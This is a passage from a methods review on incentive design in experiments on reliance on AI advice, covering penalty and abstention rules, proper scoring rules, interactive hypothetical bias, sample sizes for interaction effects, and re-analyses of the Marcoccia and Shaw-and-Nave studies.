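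At 21% accuracy, the students lost an average of 0.58 shekels per answer. They were trying to avoid errors, but they could not tell from their confidence which answers were wrong. A convincing but false answer from an AI system could mislead people in the same way. If it makes a participant 90% sure, she should answer under either +1/−1/0 or +1/−3/0, even though the second rule triples the penalty for a wrong answer.

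### Losses that nobody collects

A penalty for wrong answers works only if participants can lose the money. Researchers can't realistically collect from a crowd worker who ends a study 30 cents in debt, so many designs will need a floor, such as a rule that the total bonus cannot fall below zero. Participants who expect to finish at the floor have nothing to lose by guessing.

Suppose a participant answers six questions, gaining 10 cents for each right answer, losing 10 cents for each wrong one, and getting nothing for "I don't know." She has a 20% chance of being right on each. If losses count in full, answering all six costs her an average of 36 cents. If her total cannot fall below zero, answering all six earns her an average of 0.4 cents, and answering only one earns her an average of 2 cents. Abstaining on every question earns nothing under either rule, so the floor removes the financial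 reason to abstain for participants who should abstain because they are likely to be wrong.

Koriat and Goldsmith set such a floor by promising students that nobody would have to pay for losses. On average, students facing the ten-shekel penalty gave about 24 right answers and 3 wrong ones. A student with that result would end with −6 shekels and receive nothing. The threat of losses still made students more cautious, perhaps because they did not know how many errors they had made. In an experiment that shows participants a running total, people at zero would know that another error would cost them nothing.

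The researcher can avoid this problem by giving each participant a starting bonus of 60 cents, enough to cover six errors. The researcher can instead add 10 cents to every payment, so that a right answer earns 20 cents, a wrong one nothing and "I don't know" 10 cents. Adding the same amount to all three payments leaves the threshold at 50%. Both designs cost the researcher 60 cents more per participant than one in which losses could be collected.

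Participants may treat these designs differently unless they care only about average earnings. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalizing errors and rewarding blanks are equivalent only if people are indifferent to risk. It also reports a field experiment in which students behaved differently under the two rules, as risk aversion would predict.

The evidence on whether wording alone matters is mixed. Krawczyk (2011), in *To answer or not to answer?*, varied how the scoring was described in two exams at the University of Warsaw, so that only half of the students faced explicit penalty points. The wording had no effect on how many questions they answered. Wagner (2016) tested 1,377 elementary-school pupils, who answered more questions when the scoring was presented in terms of losses. If people start with full marks and lose some for a blank as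 well as for an error, loss aversion may favor guessing over abstaining, because a guess may look like a chance to avoid a loss.

Until there is better evidence, researchers should compare abstention rates only between groups that saw the same rule in the same words, because a difference between two studies may be due to the wording.

### Paying for stated probabilities

Abstention shows only whether a participant's confidence was above or below some threshold. Researchers can learn more by asking her how likely her answer is to be right. They can also pay her according to the number she states, but a badly chosen payment formula rewards exaggeration.

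Suppose a participant states a probability q and earns q dollars if her answer is right and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong. If she is 80% sure, she earns an average of 68 cents by stating 80% and 80 cents by stating 100%, so she should claim to be certain.

A scoring rule is proper if people maximize their average payment by stating their true probability. It is strictly proper if every other number earns them less. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. With a maximum of 100 cents, it pays

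100 − 100(1 − q)² cents if the answer is right

100 − 100q² cents if the answer is wrong

The table shows what this means for a participant who is 80% sure.

| Stated probability | Cents if right | Cents if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Participants earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe, but they lose little by misstating it slightly. Stating a probability 10 percentage points too low costs them an average of one cent when the maximum payment is a dollar, and a tenth of a cent when it is 10 cents. The rule also assumes that people care only about average earnings. With a maximum of a dollar, someone who dislikes risk may prefer to say 50% and take a certain 75 cents.

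Economists developed the binarized scoring rule to deal with risk aversion. It replaces the cents in the table with percentage chances of winning a fixed prize. Because the participant either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should answer honestly, however much they dislike risk.

This rule produced the many false reports in the experiment Gneezy cites. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance, such as 80%, that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one. The students then reported how likely the red urn was, for a chance to win $8. The researchers told all of them that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the exact chances of winning.

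Students who saw the exact chances gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Most of the additional false reports were too close to 50%.

The table suggests why. Suppose a student knows that the red urn has an 80% chance but reports 70%. Her chance of the prize falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, but the change looks worthwhile because she gives up 5 percentage points to gain 15.

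Danz and colleagues tested this explanation in other groups. Some students received no figures at first but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Another 162 students chose between the pairs of chances without stating a probability, and most did not choose the best pair. When students had a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning, their reports no longer shifted toward 50%, although false reports remained common.

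The ordinary quadratic rule had the same weakness. In an online version, explaining the payments raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

Answers that drift toward 50% can hide a real effect. Suppose AI advice raises average confidence from 40% to 80%, but 30% of participants in both groups report 50% whatever they believe. The measured average then rises from 43% to 71%, or 28 points instead of 40. Danz and colleagues showed that this can change a study's conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest. The gap was 15 percentage points when participants did not see the details of the payment rule, but only 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when they did.

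A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), extended the criticism to the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs and says their incentives discourage honest reports. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa) uses the original laboratory data, so it can check and extend the analysis but cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

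Hiding the payment figures would avoid the problem, but it makes the payment less salient, and Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this approach. As a compromise, they told another group how the computer would determine the winner, without giving the chances for each possible report. This group gave false reports 24.5% of the time, close to the rate with no explanation.

They also suggest asking for less precise answers. If a theory predicts that people will act once they are more than 30% sure of something, a researcher can ask whether they are above or below 30%. A paid "I don't know" option similarly shows whether a participant's confidence is above a threshold. Under +1/−3/0, a participant who answers indicates that she is more than 75% sure, as long as she understands the rule and is not especially averse to losses.

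For most experiments on AI advice, it is probably best to pay participants based on their choice to answer or abstain and the accuracy of their answers, and to ask about their confidence without paying for it. The payments for answering and abstaining take one line to explain. Participants may rate their confidence carelessly if they aren't paid for it, but they have no financial reason to move their ratings toward 50%.

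### Checking an abstention measure

A reviewer can judge most abstention measures with four questions:

1. Do the researchers state the answer threshold? If not, readers can calculate it from the three payments. In a yes-or-no task, it should be above 50%. With a flat fee there is no threshold, and with a bonus for right answers alone, abstaining is always a mistake.

2. Can participants actually lose the money? The starting bonus should cover the largest possible loss, or the lowest payment should be zero with a positive payment for abstaining. If the total has a floor, the paper should report how many people reached it.

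3. Did the researchers test whether participants understood the rule? It is not enough to ask what a right answer earns. Participants should also have to say what they get for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", and whether abstaining could affect their base pay.

4. Did participants rate their own confidence for each question, including those they left unanswered? These ratings can show why AI advice reduced abstention. If people still answer only when they feel at least 70% sure, but feel that sure more often, the advice has raised their confidence. If they now answer when they feel only 40% sure, it has lowered their threshold. The timing of the ratings needs care. Koriat and Goldsmith's students used an average threshold of 75% if they had first answered and rated every question, and 56% if they had started with the version that allowed blanks. The groups being compared should therefore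 give their ratings at the same point.

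## Testing whether stakes change the effect under study

Most experiments on AI advice test whether an intervention, such as a warning, an explanation or a delay before the advice appears, changes reliance. Researchers need to know whether it would change reliance by the same amount if participants had more to lose. They cannot learn this from the studies of patience and risk that found similar average choices with and without payment, because those studies did not test an intervention. Fitzgerald argues that such results are therefore no reason to stop paying participants in most modern experiments.

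### Why comparing averages is not enough

In Fitzgerald's terms, an elicitation experiment measures how people behave, for example how often they accept wrong advice. An intervention experiment measures how much something changes that behavior. For an experiment that randomly assigns both a warning and the stakes, the model is

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + μ

Y is the outcome, here the percentage of wrong recommendations that a participant accepts. D is 1 for participants who see the warning and 0 for the rest. S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. The other terms are:

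- α, the average outcome with real stakes and no warning
- β₁, the warning's effect with real stakes
- β₂, the effect of making the stakes hypothetical when there is no warning
- β₃, the amount by which the warning's effect changes when the stakes become hypothetical
- μ, everything else that makes participants differ

The warning changes the outcome by β₁ with real stakes and by β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical stakes. The difference, β₃, is the interactive hypothetical bias.

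Classical hypothetical bias, the change in the average outcome, is β₂ for participants without the warning and β₂ + β₃ for those with it. If a share E[D] of the participants see the warning, the average change is

(1 − E[D]) × β₂ + E[D] × (β₂ + β₃) = β₂ + E[D] × β₃

The two parts of this sum can cancel out, as in the following invented example, in which half of the participants see the warning.

| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
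|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Paid | 35% | 35% | none |

Here β₁ is 0, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is −10. The classical bias is 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, and participants accept 35% of wrong advice on average whether or not they are paid. The warning works only on people who aren't paid, but a researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that payment was unnecessary.

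The same researcher would have measured a classical bias of +5 points if nobody had seen the warning, and −5 if everybody had. The researcher could not tell from any of these three figures that β₃ is −10. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and distrust an unpaid study's estimate of the warning's effect because the classical bias is large. If paying people lowers overreliance by 30 points both with and without the warning, the unpaid study still measures the warning's effect correctly.

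Two studies by Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no significant difference in average choices between real and hypothetical payments. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited at least one of these studies. According to Fitzgerald, 15 of the 46 did so to justify using data from purely hypothetical experiments.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues found that physicians were less averse to financial risk than students. They used unpaid choices and justified this partly by citing one of those two studies. If payment affects physicians and students differently, the true gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. The same could happen in an unpaid experiment that compares how doctors and laypeople rely on AI.

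### Three experiments re-analyzed

Fitzgerald planned to compare the two biases across a whole literature, but few experiments had varied both the stakes and an intervention and had public data, so the paper re-analyzes three. The figures in brackets are standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Experiment | Intervention | Classical bias | Interactive bias |
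|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccato and colleagues: share of €5 given away | Describing the choice as giving instead of taking | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
| Fang and colleagues: choosing to buy a yogurt | A virtual-reality supermarket | +18.2 points (4.0) | +4.9 points (8.0) |
| Enke and colleagues: numerical answers from 0 to 100 | An irrelevant number shown first | +6.0 (2.3) | +0.019 per point of the number shown (0.074) |

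In the experiment by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided €5 between an envelope for themselves and one for a stranger. In the "give" version the money started in their own envelope, and in the "take" version it started in the stranger's. When the stakes were hypothetical, people gave away about 9 percentage points more of the money, but the effect of the "give" version relative to the "take" version was about 10 points lower.

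The sign of the interactive bias depends on which version one calls the treatment, so the opposite signs of the two biases, which Fitzgerald emphasizes, are less striking than they sound. If "take" were the treatment, the interactive bias would be +9.5 and the signs would match. The size of the interactive bias matters more. The estimate is as large as the classical bias, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −20 points to just above zero.

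Fang and colleagues asked people to choose between two yogurts or neither, at four sets of prices. With real stakes, anyone who chose a yogurt had to pay for it. Hypothetical stakes made people much more likely to choose a yogurt but did not significantly change the effect of virtual reality. The interval for that change runs from about −11 to +21 points, so it could be as large as the increase in average purchases. One of the unpaid groups also saw photographs of the products, and no paid group did, so the photographs may explain part of the difference between paid and unpaid groups.

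Fitzgerald reports that the interactive bias in the experiment by Enke and colleagues is 99.7% smaller than the classical one. Most of that difference comes from the units, as Fitzgerald partly acknowledges. The interactive bias is the change per point of the irrelevant number, and people saw numbers up to 100. For two participants whose numbers differed by 50, hypothetical stakes would widen the gap between their answers by about 1 point. The interval runs from −6 to +8, so a bias of 6 points, as large as the classical one, is still possible. Practice or fatigue could also explain part of either bias, since the unpaid questions came first.

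None of the three interactive biases is significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level, so the re-analyses do not show that stakes often change effects. But Fitzgerald is right that a statistically insignificant bias may still be large. To show that a bias is negligible, researchers have to specify in advance how large it must be to matter, then show that the data rule out a bias of that size or larger. This method, called equivalence testing, is rare in this literature.

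The clearest reversal that Fitzgerald cites is from a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues. Donation-based incentives lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but increased the number who actually did. Stated and actual choices were still strongly correlated, so a researcher who checked only whether people did what they had said would have seen little reason to doubt the survey answers.

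Economists also expect real stakes to make results less noisy, but the spread of people's answers is a poor guide to how precisely an experiment measures an effect. Suppose inattentive people who divide imaginary money always split it equally, whether the task is worded as giving or taking. Their equal splits reduce the overall spread, but the wording now affects only some participants, which can make its average effect harder to estimate.

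### Comparing paid studies with unpaid ones

A cheaper approach would be to compare the effects found in existing paid and unpaid experiments. Li and colleagues did this for studies of how irrelevant numbers influence the prices people will pay or accept. They found no significant difference and concluded that real stakes had no discernible impact on that influence.

Fitzgerald objects that researchers choose whether to pay, and that those who do may differ from the others in many ways. If economists pay economics students and psychologists run unpaid experiments on psychology students, comparing the results also compares two kinds of student. The 97 papers on AI advice that Kaur and colleagues reviewed would present the same difficulty, because researchers who offered a bonus may also have chosen harder tasks or written more careful instructions. These differences could create a gap between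 paid and unpaid studies or hide a real effect of payment.

### How many participants it takes

The reliable way to measure interactive bias is to randomly assign both the intervention and the stakes in a two-by-two design. This takes many participants, as Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

If N participants are divided equally among the four groups, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the warning's average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N because it is a difference between two halves of the sample. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires four times as many participants. An interaction half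 as large requires sixteen times as many.

For example, suppose a warning reduces overreliance by 10 points on average, and participants' rates of overreliance have a standard deviation of 30 points. The researcher needs about 280 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect (called 80% power). The next table shows how many participants the researcher needs to detect a difference between the paid and unpaid effects with the same power, and what they cost at £1.50 each.

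| Reduction when unpaid | Reduction when paid | Difference | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 20 points | 280 | £420 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | 1,130 | £1,700 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 4,520 | £6,800 |

A study of 280 people that also tests the effect of stakes has only a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point difference in the last row. Gelman adds that even a significant result from such a study is misleading, because the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

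Researchers often want to know whether the result of an existing unpaid study would hold if participants were paid. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates the sample size for this kind of follow-up. If the original study had 100 participants in two groups, a two-by-two study needs 400 to have the same power when the new condition eliminates the effect, and 800 when it reduces the effect by 70%. These multiples are based on the effect in the original study, whereas Gelman's are based on the average effect across both conditions.

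To save money, many researchers test the effect separately in each condition instead of testing whether the two effects differ. Suppose a warning reduces overreliance by 10 points without pay and 6 points with pay, each with a standard error of 4. The difference between the two effects is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance. These results therefore don't show that the warning stops working when people are paid, even though only the unpaid effect is statistically significant.

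An experiment with all four groups can still give a wrong estimate if the analysis leaves out the interaction. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 experiments from leading economics journals that had tested several treatments at once, and found that 19 were analyzed without the interactions. Leaving them out increases power if they are zero but leads to incorrect conclusions if they are not. In the invented example with the averages of 35%, leaving out the interaction would produce an effect of −5 points, which is wrong for both the paid and the unpaid participants.

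### Percentage points or proportions

Whether stakes change an effect can also depend on whether the researcher expresses it in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose a warning lowers overreliance from 40% to 30% among unpaid participants, a reduction of 10 percentage points or one quarter. If paid participants start at 20%, a drop to 10% would be the same reduction in percentage points, while a drop to 15% would be the same proportional reduction.

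| Paid overreliance falls from 20% to | Reduction | Larger effect in points | Larger effect in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points, or 50% | no difference | paid |
| 15% | 5 points, or 25% | unpaid | no difference |
| 12% | 8 points, or 40% | unpaid | paid |

Researchers could correctly describe the data in the last row as showing either that payment weakens the warning's effect or that payment strengthens it.

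Researchers often analyze yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, which uses a third scale, odds. The odds here are the chance of accepting wrong advice divided by the chance of rejecting it. On this scale, payment would not change the effect if paid overreliance fell from 20% to 13.8%. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula for an interaction on each of the three scales.

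Whether payment changes a warning's effect can depend on the scale used to measure it. If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least the additive or the multiplicative scale, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. So if payment and the warning both reduce overreliance, payment must change the warning's effect on at least one of those scales. The direction of the difference is the same on every scale if the warning's effect reverses between the paid and unpaid conditions, or if it is present in one and absent in the other. For example, a warning that changes nothing among paid participants has no effect on them in percentage points, proportions or odds.

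Whether to report an effect as an absolute difference or a proportion depends on what the result is for. A hospital wants to know how many errors a warning will prevent. If its AI system gives 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, lowering the rate at which staff accept them by 10 percentage points prevents 100 errors, and lowering it by 5 points prevents 50. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, likewise describes differences in absolute rates as the accepted choice for public-health purposes, but it recommends proportions for understanding a mechanism that works in stages.

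Reliance could work in stages too. Perhaps payment halves the number of people who accept wrong advice without opening the file, and the warning then persuades a quarter of those who still would to open it and catch the error. The warning would reduce overreliance from 40% to 30% without pay and from 20% to 15% with it. It would prevent half as many errors among paid participants, even though it persuaded the same share of inattentive people in both groups. Researchers should choose the scale, such as percentage points or proportional reduction, before they see the data, and report the averages for all four groups so that readers can calculate the effect on other scales.

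### What a researcher with a smaller budget can claim

A researcher who can afford only 280 participants should usually pay all of them according to their performance. A two-by-two design would put only 140 in the paid condition, leaving about an even chance of detecting a 10-point effect there. Paying all 280 for performance raises that chance to 80%, and it need not cost more, since the bonus can replace part of the base payment. The researcher will not learn whether payment matters, but will learn how well the warning works when people are paid for correct answers, which is more useful. For the same reason, a researcher choosing between small and large bonuses should usually offer everyone the large one, at least if the budget covers it.

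Fitzgerald also recommends a cheaper form of real stakes, in which researchers pay for randomly chosen decisions or pay randomly chosen participants. The recommendation is partly practical, because most studies of these schemes have also compared only average outcomes. Fitzgerald would rather economists accept the schemes as a convention than wait for expensive experiments on whether they change each intervention's effect. For studies of AI advice, paying every participant for one random decision is still safer than paying only some participants.

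To test whether stakes matter, a study can have each participant work on some cases for a bonus and on others without one. Comparing each person's paid and unpaid work removes differences between people in ability and habit, which may considerably reduce the number of participants needed. The order of the two parts should be random. Participants may still try less on the unpaid cases because they have seen that other cases earn a bonus, which would exaggerate the effect of the stakes.

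Small two-by-two studies are still worth publishing if they report the uncertainty. With 280 participants and the same standard deviation as before, the 95% interval for the interaction extends 14 points either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would be compatible with stakes weakening or strengthening the warning's effect by up to 14 points, so it would not show that stakes made no difference.

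Unpaid data can sometimes support a claim about the direction of an effect. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares five field studies of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence behavior, with 20 experiments that described similar situations to 16,114 people. The hypothetical versions nearly always matched the direction of the real effect, but their estimates of its size varied widely, so they are unreliable for comparing costs and benefits.

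That is good evidence for simple interventions, but weaker evidence for an explanation that helps only people who make the effort to check it. An unpaid study that finds no benefit from such an explanation should not be enough reason to abandon it.

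## What happened when following wrong AI advice cost money

When researchers paid people a few cents for correct answers, people followed wrong AI advice less often, but still did so most of the time. Two research teams reported this in 2026, one using questions about films and the other logic puzzles. Both randomly chose which participants to pay for correct answers. Payment was the only difference between the groups in the film experiments, but in the puzzle experiment, paid participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right.

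### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people from Prolific, who earned a base fee of £0.30. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could abstain by writing "I don't know" or leaving the space blank.

The researchers chose details that rarely appear online, so that a language model would probably make something up. They used StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash and did not tell participants its name.

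In the first experiment (314 people), participants who could send each question to the AI abstained on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for those without AI. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment (310 people) participants who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model had given earlier. Participants with AI abstained on 3% of questions, compared with 44% for those without it. In both experiments, a wrong answer cost participants no more than leaving the question blank.

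In the other three experiments, half of the participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining, so answering would make them money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Half of the participants with money at stake and half of those without it had access to AI, which made four groups of about 200 people in each experiment.

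Study 2 (812 people) explained the payment rule once, at the start, and asked participants to rate their confidence after every question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the payment rule with each question. Study 4 (853 people) was like Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | AI | Payment | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Requests for advice (of 6) |
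|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | flat fee | 17.3% | 27.6% | 55.1% | |
| 2 | no | ±10 cents | 21.1% | 33.4% | 45.5% | |
| 2 | yes | flat fee | 1.4% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 5.44 |
| 2 | yes | ±10 cents | 1.8% | 17.3% | 80.9% | 4.93 |
| 3 | no | flat fee | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% | |
| 3 | no | ±10 cents | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% | |
| 3 | yes | flat fee | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% | 5.27 |
| 3 | yes | ±10 cents | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% | 4.53 |
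| 4 | no | flat fee | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% | |
| 4 | no | ±10 cents | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% | |
| 4 | yes | flat fee | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% | automatic |
| 4 | yes | ±10 cents | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% | automatic |

The "wrong" column is the share left after subtracting abstentions and right answers. This works only if the share of right answers is out of all six questions, as Marcoccia and colleagues' definition implies. The Study 3 data also fit that definition. If the share were out of answered questions only, anyone who abstained on all six would have no score. Only one of 843 people had no score, even though the paid group without AI abstained on 41% of questions.

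### How the money changed the answers

In Study 3, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points among people paid a flat fee. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have left blank, and the other 17 came from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Many of those right answers may have been guesses. The answer key accepts "a car" for the vehicle one character drives, and green, brown or blue for the color of a turtle. Someone who had never seen the turtle film might well have guessed green and been right, although two of the three recorded AI answers wrongly gave the color as grey or yellow.

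Marcoccia and colleagues describe the recorded answers as incorrect, but two of the eighteen contain an answer that is correct under their key. These are that the turtle is green and that the football shirts are white with blue trim. A participant who copied the AI every time would have been right on about 11% of questions, or 6% if the coders rejected the shirt answer. People with AI and a flat fee were right on 7% to 10.5%, about the same as if they had always copied the AI.

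In all three studies, people with AI gave more right answers when money was at stake. The gains were 5.5 to 7 percentage points, or roughly a third of the right answers lost to the AI's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues write at one point that incentives improve accuracy when AI advice is "unavailable", but this must be a slip. In Study 4, which they are discussing, right answers doubled from 7% to 14% with AI and stayed at 27% without it. Study 2 was the only one in which money also helped people without AI.

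In Study 3, people with money at stake asked the AI for advice an average of 0.74 fewer times over six questions, a drop of about 12 percentage points. Right answers and abstentions together rose by almost the same amount, so the increase may have come entirely from questions where people no longer asked. In Study 4, nobody could avoid the advice, and the money still increased right answers and abstentions by 13 points, so some people must have read the AI's answer and rejected it.

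Participants with AI may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But participants without AI had the same financial reason to search the web, and in Studies 3 and 4 the money did not make them more accurate. Web searches could therefore explain the accuracy gain among participants with AI only if doubtful AI answers prompted them to search.

Across the three studies, access to AI lowered the share of right answers by an average of 18 percentage points with a flat fee and 13 points with money at stake. A flat-fee experiment would therefore have correctly shown that the AI did harm, but overstated that harm by more than a third. This gap is called an interactive hypothetical bias. It is about 5 points here, and the combined data are consistent with a gap of 2 to 8 points. Marcoccia and colleagues did not plan the analyses of right answers in advance, so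 the estimate needs to be tested in a new study, preferably with different questions.

### How the money changed abstention

Marcoccia and colleagues planned their analyses around abstention, predicting that the money would make people abstain more and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies and concluded that AI and stakes acted "largely independently". Study 3 shows that whether this is true depends on the scale.

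| | Flat fee | ±10 cents | Increase in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 31.7% | 40.7% | 9 | 1.5 |
| With AI | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6 | 4.9 |

The money had a slightly smaller effect on people with AI when measured in percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance, but a much larger effect on them when measured in odds. Study 4 shows the same pattern, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.2 without AI and 6.3 with it. In Study 2, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 in both groups. The prediction that AI would weaken the effect of stakes therefore fails on either scale, but only the analysis in percentage points supports the conclusion that AI and stakes acted independently.

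In Study 3, access to AI eliminated 95% of abstentions when participants received a flat fee and 81% when they had money at stake. The reductions were similar in percentage points (30 and 33), but the proportions show that people with AI still respond to a penalty.

Study 3 alone could have missed a sizable difference, since it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it was about 12 percentage points or more. The three studies combined give a better estimate, in which putting money at stake made the AI's effect on abstention about 2 points larger, with a 95% interval from 2 points smaller to 6 points larger. That difference is small compared with the 16 to 33 points by which the AI lowered abstention, so a flat-fee study would have measured this effect fairly well.

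Ten cents may have been too little to change much, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know what larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation would do. How they presented the payments may also have mattered. The money did not significantly affect abstention in Study 2, which explained the rule once, but it did in Study 3, which repeated the rule with every question. That would fit the idea that payments need to be salient. But Study 3 also dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, so the reminders may not be the reason.

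The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mixed figures from two experiments when it reported that incentives raised abstention from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. The 3% and the 44% come from the second experiment, in which nobody had money at stake, and the 8% comes from Study 3. Within Study 3, the money raised abstention from 2% to 8%, and people with the same money at stake but no AI abstained on 41% of questions.

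### What following the AI cost

People with AI in Study 3 were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, so under the payment rule they lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, or about 3 cents in total. Anyone could have avoided losing money by answering "I don't know" to all six questions.

The other two studies had similar results. People with AI lost 6.4 cents per question in both, while people without it lost 1.2 cents in Study 2 and 0.7 cents in Study 4. These losses are substantial compared with the payments in many experiments on AI advice, because the base fee of £0.30 is only about 40 cents.

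It is less clear whether participants actually lost the money. Marcoccia and colleagues do not say whether they deducted losses from the base fee. The fee was too small to cover every loss, because a participant with six wrong answers owed 60 cents. Either some participants had other money to lose, or the researchers did not collect all of the losses.

If the bonus could not fall below zero, anyone who expected this had less reason to abstain. The experiments may therefore understate how much a penalty increases abstention when people know they will have to pay it. A repeat of the study would need a starting bonus large enough to cover the penalties for six errors.

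### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The main objection to these experiments is that participants may have had good reason to expect the AI to be right. A participant who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time expects to earn 6 cents for each answer she copies. She actually loses 8 or 9 cents, but she can't learn this from the experiment.

Larger payments would not correct this mistake. A person who believes the AI is right 80% of the time has even more reason to copy it at £10 per question than at 10 cents. In Holstein and colleagues' model, higher stakes make effort matter less but do not change how accurate people think the AI is.

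The AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment was usually wrong, but an ordinary user could reasonably have expected good answers from it. Most participants had probably used better AI systems, and when the researchers tried the six questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The researchers argue that the AI's high error rate rules out sensible delegation, but that would follow only if participants could tell that its answers were wrong.

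The confidence ratings from Study 2, on a scale from 0 to 100, support the objection.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| ±10 cents | 37.7 | 73.5 |

If a rating of 73.5 means that people with AI believed they had a 73.5% chance of being right, they could expect an answer to be worth 4.7 cents on average, so it made sense for them to abstain rarely. They followed the payment rule sensibly, but their belief was badly mistaken. Koriat and Goldsmith's students did the same when they felt sure that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

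The people without AI seem to have followed the rule less well. They answered 79% of the questions, although their average confidence was 37.7. Even if their confidence was zero on every question they skipped, it would have averaged about 48 on the questions they answered, just below the level at which answering pays. The ratings are only a rough guide, since participants rated how confident they felt rather than stating a probability.

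Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The ratings fit a simpler explanation: the threshold stays the same, and the advice makes people more confident. A researcher could compare the two explanations by estimating each person's threshold from the individual ratings, but people with AI abstained so rarely in Study 2 that the estimates for them would be very uncertain.

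Still, mistaken beliefs about the AI do not fully explain why people followed it. People rejected its answers more often when money was at stake, which would not have happened if they had followed it only because they expected it to be right. Some people on a flat fee were probably copying its answers to save effort.

It is also odd that people with money at stake asked for advice less often, since asking took one click and they could ignore the answer. Perhaps some distrusted the AI and would have asked it only to save themselves thinking when no money was at stake. Others may have thought that a bonus for correct answers was meant to reward their own knowledge. Both explanations could be true even if people had not thought carefully about the AI's accuracy, and the researchers did not ask them how accurate they thought it was.

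### Pay combined with feedback

If mistaken beliefs are the problem, telling people when they are wrong should help more than money alone. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested pay and feedback together in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers to seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, such as the bat-and-ball problem.

Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Because the AI was right about half the time, Shaw and Nave could also see whether people rejected good advice. The film experiments could hardly show this, since almost any rejection of the AI's answers looked like good judgment.

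In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory and were not paid for performance. Those without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

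Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they did not observe scrutiny directly. They counted it as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong AI answer, although someone who read the explanation closely and found it convincing would have given the same answer.

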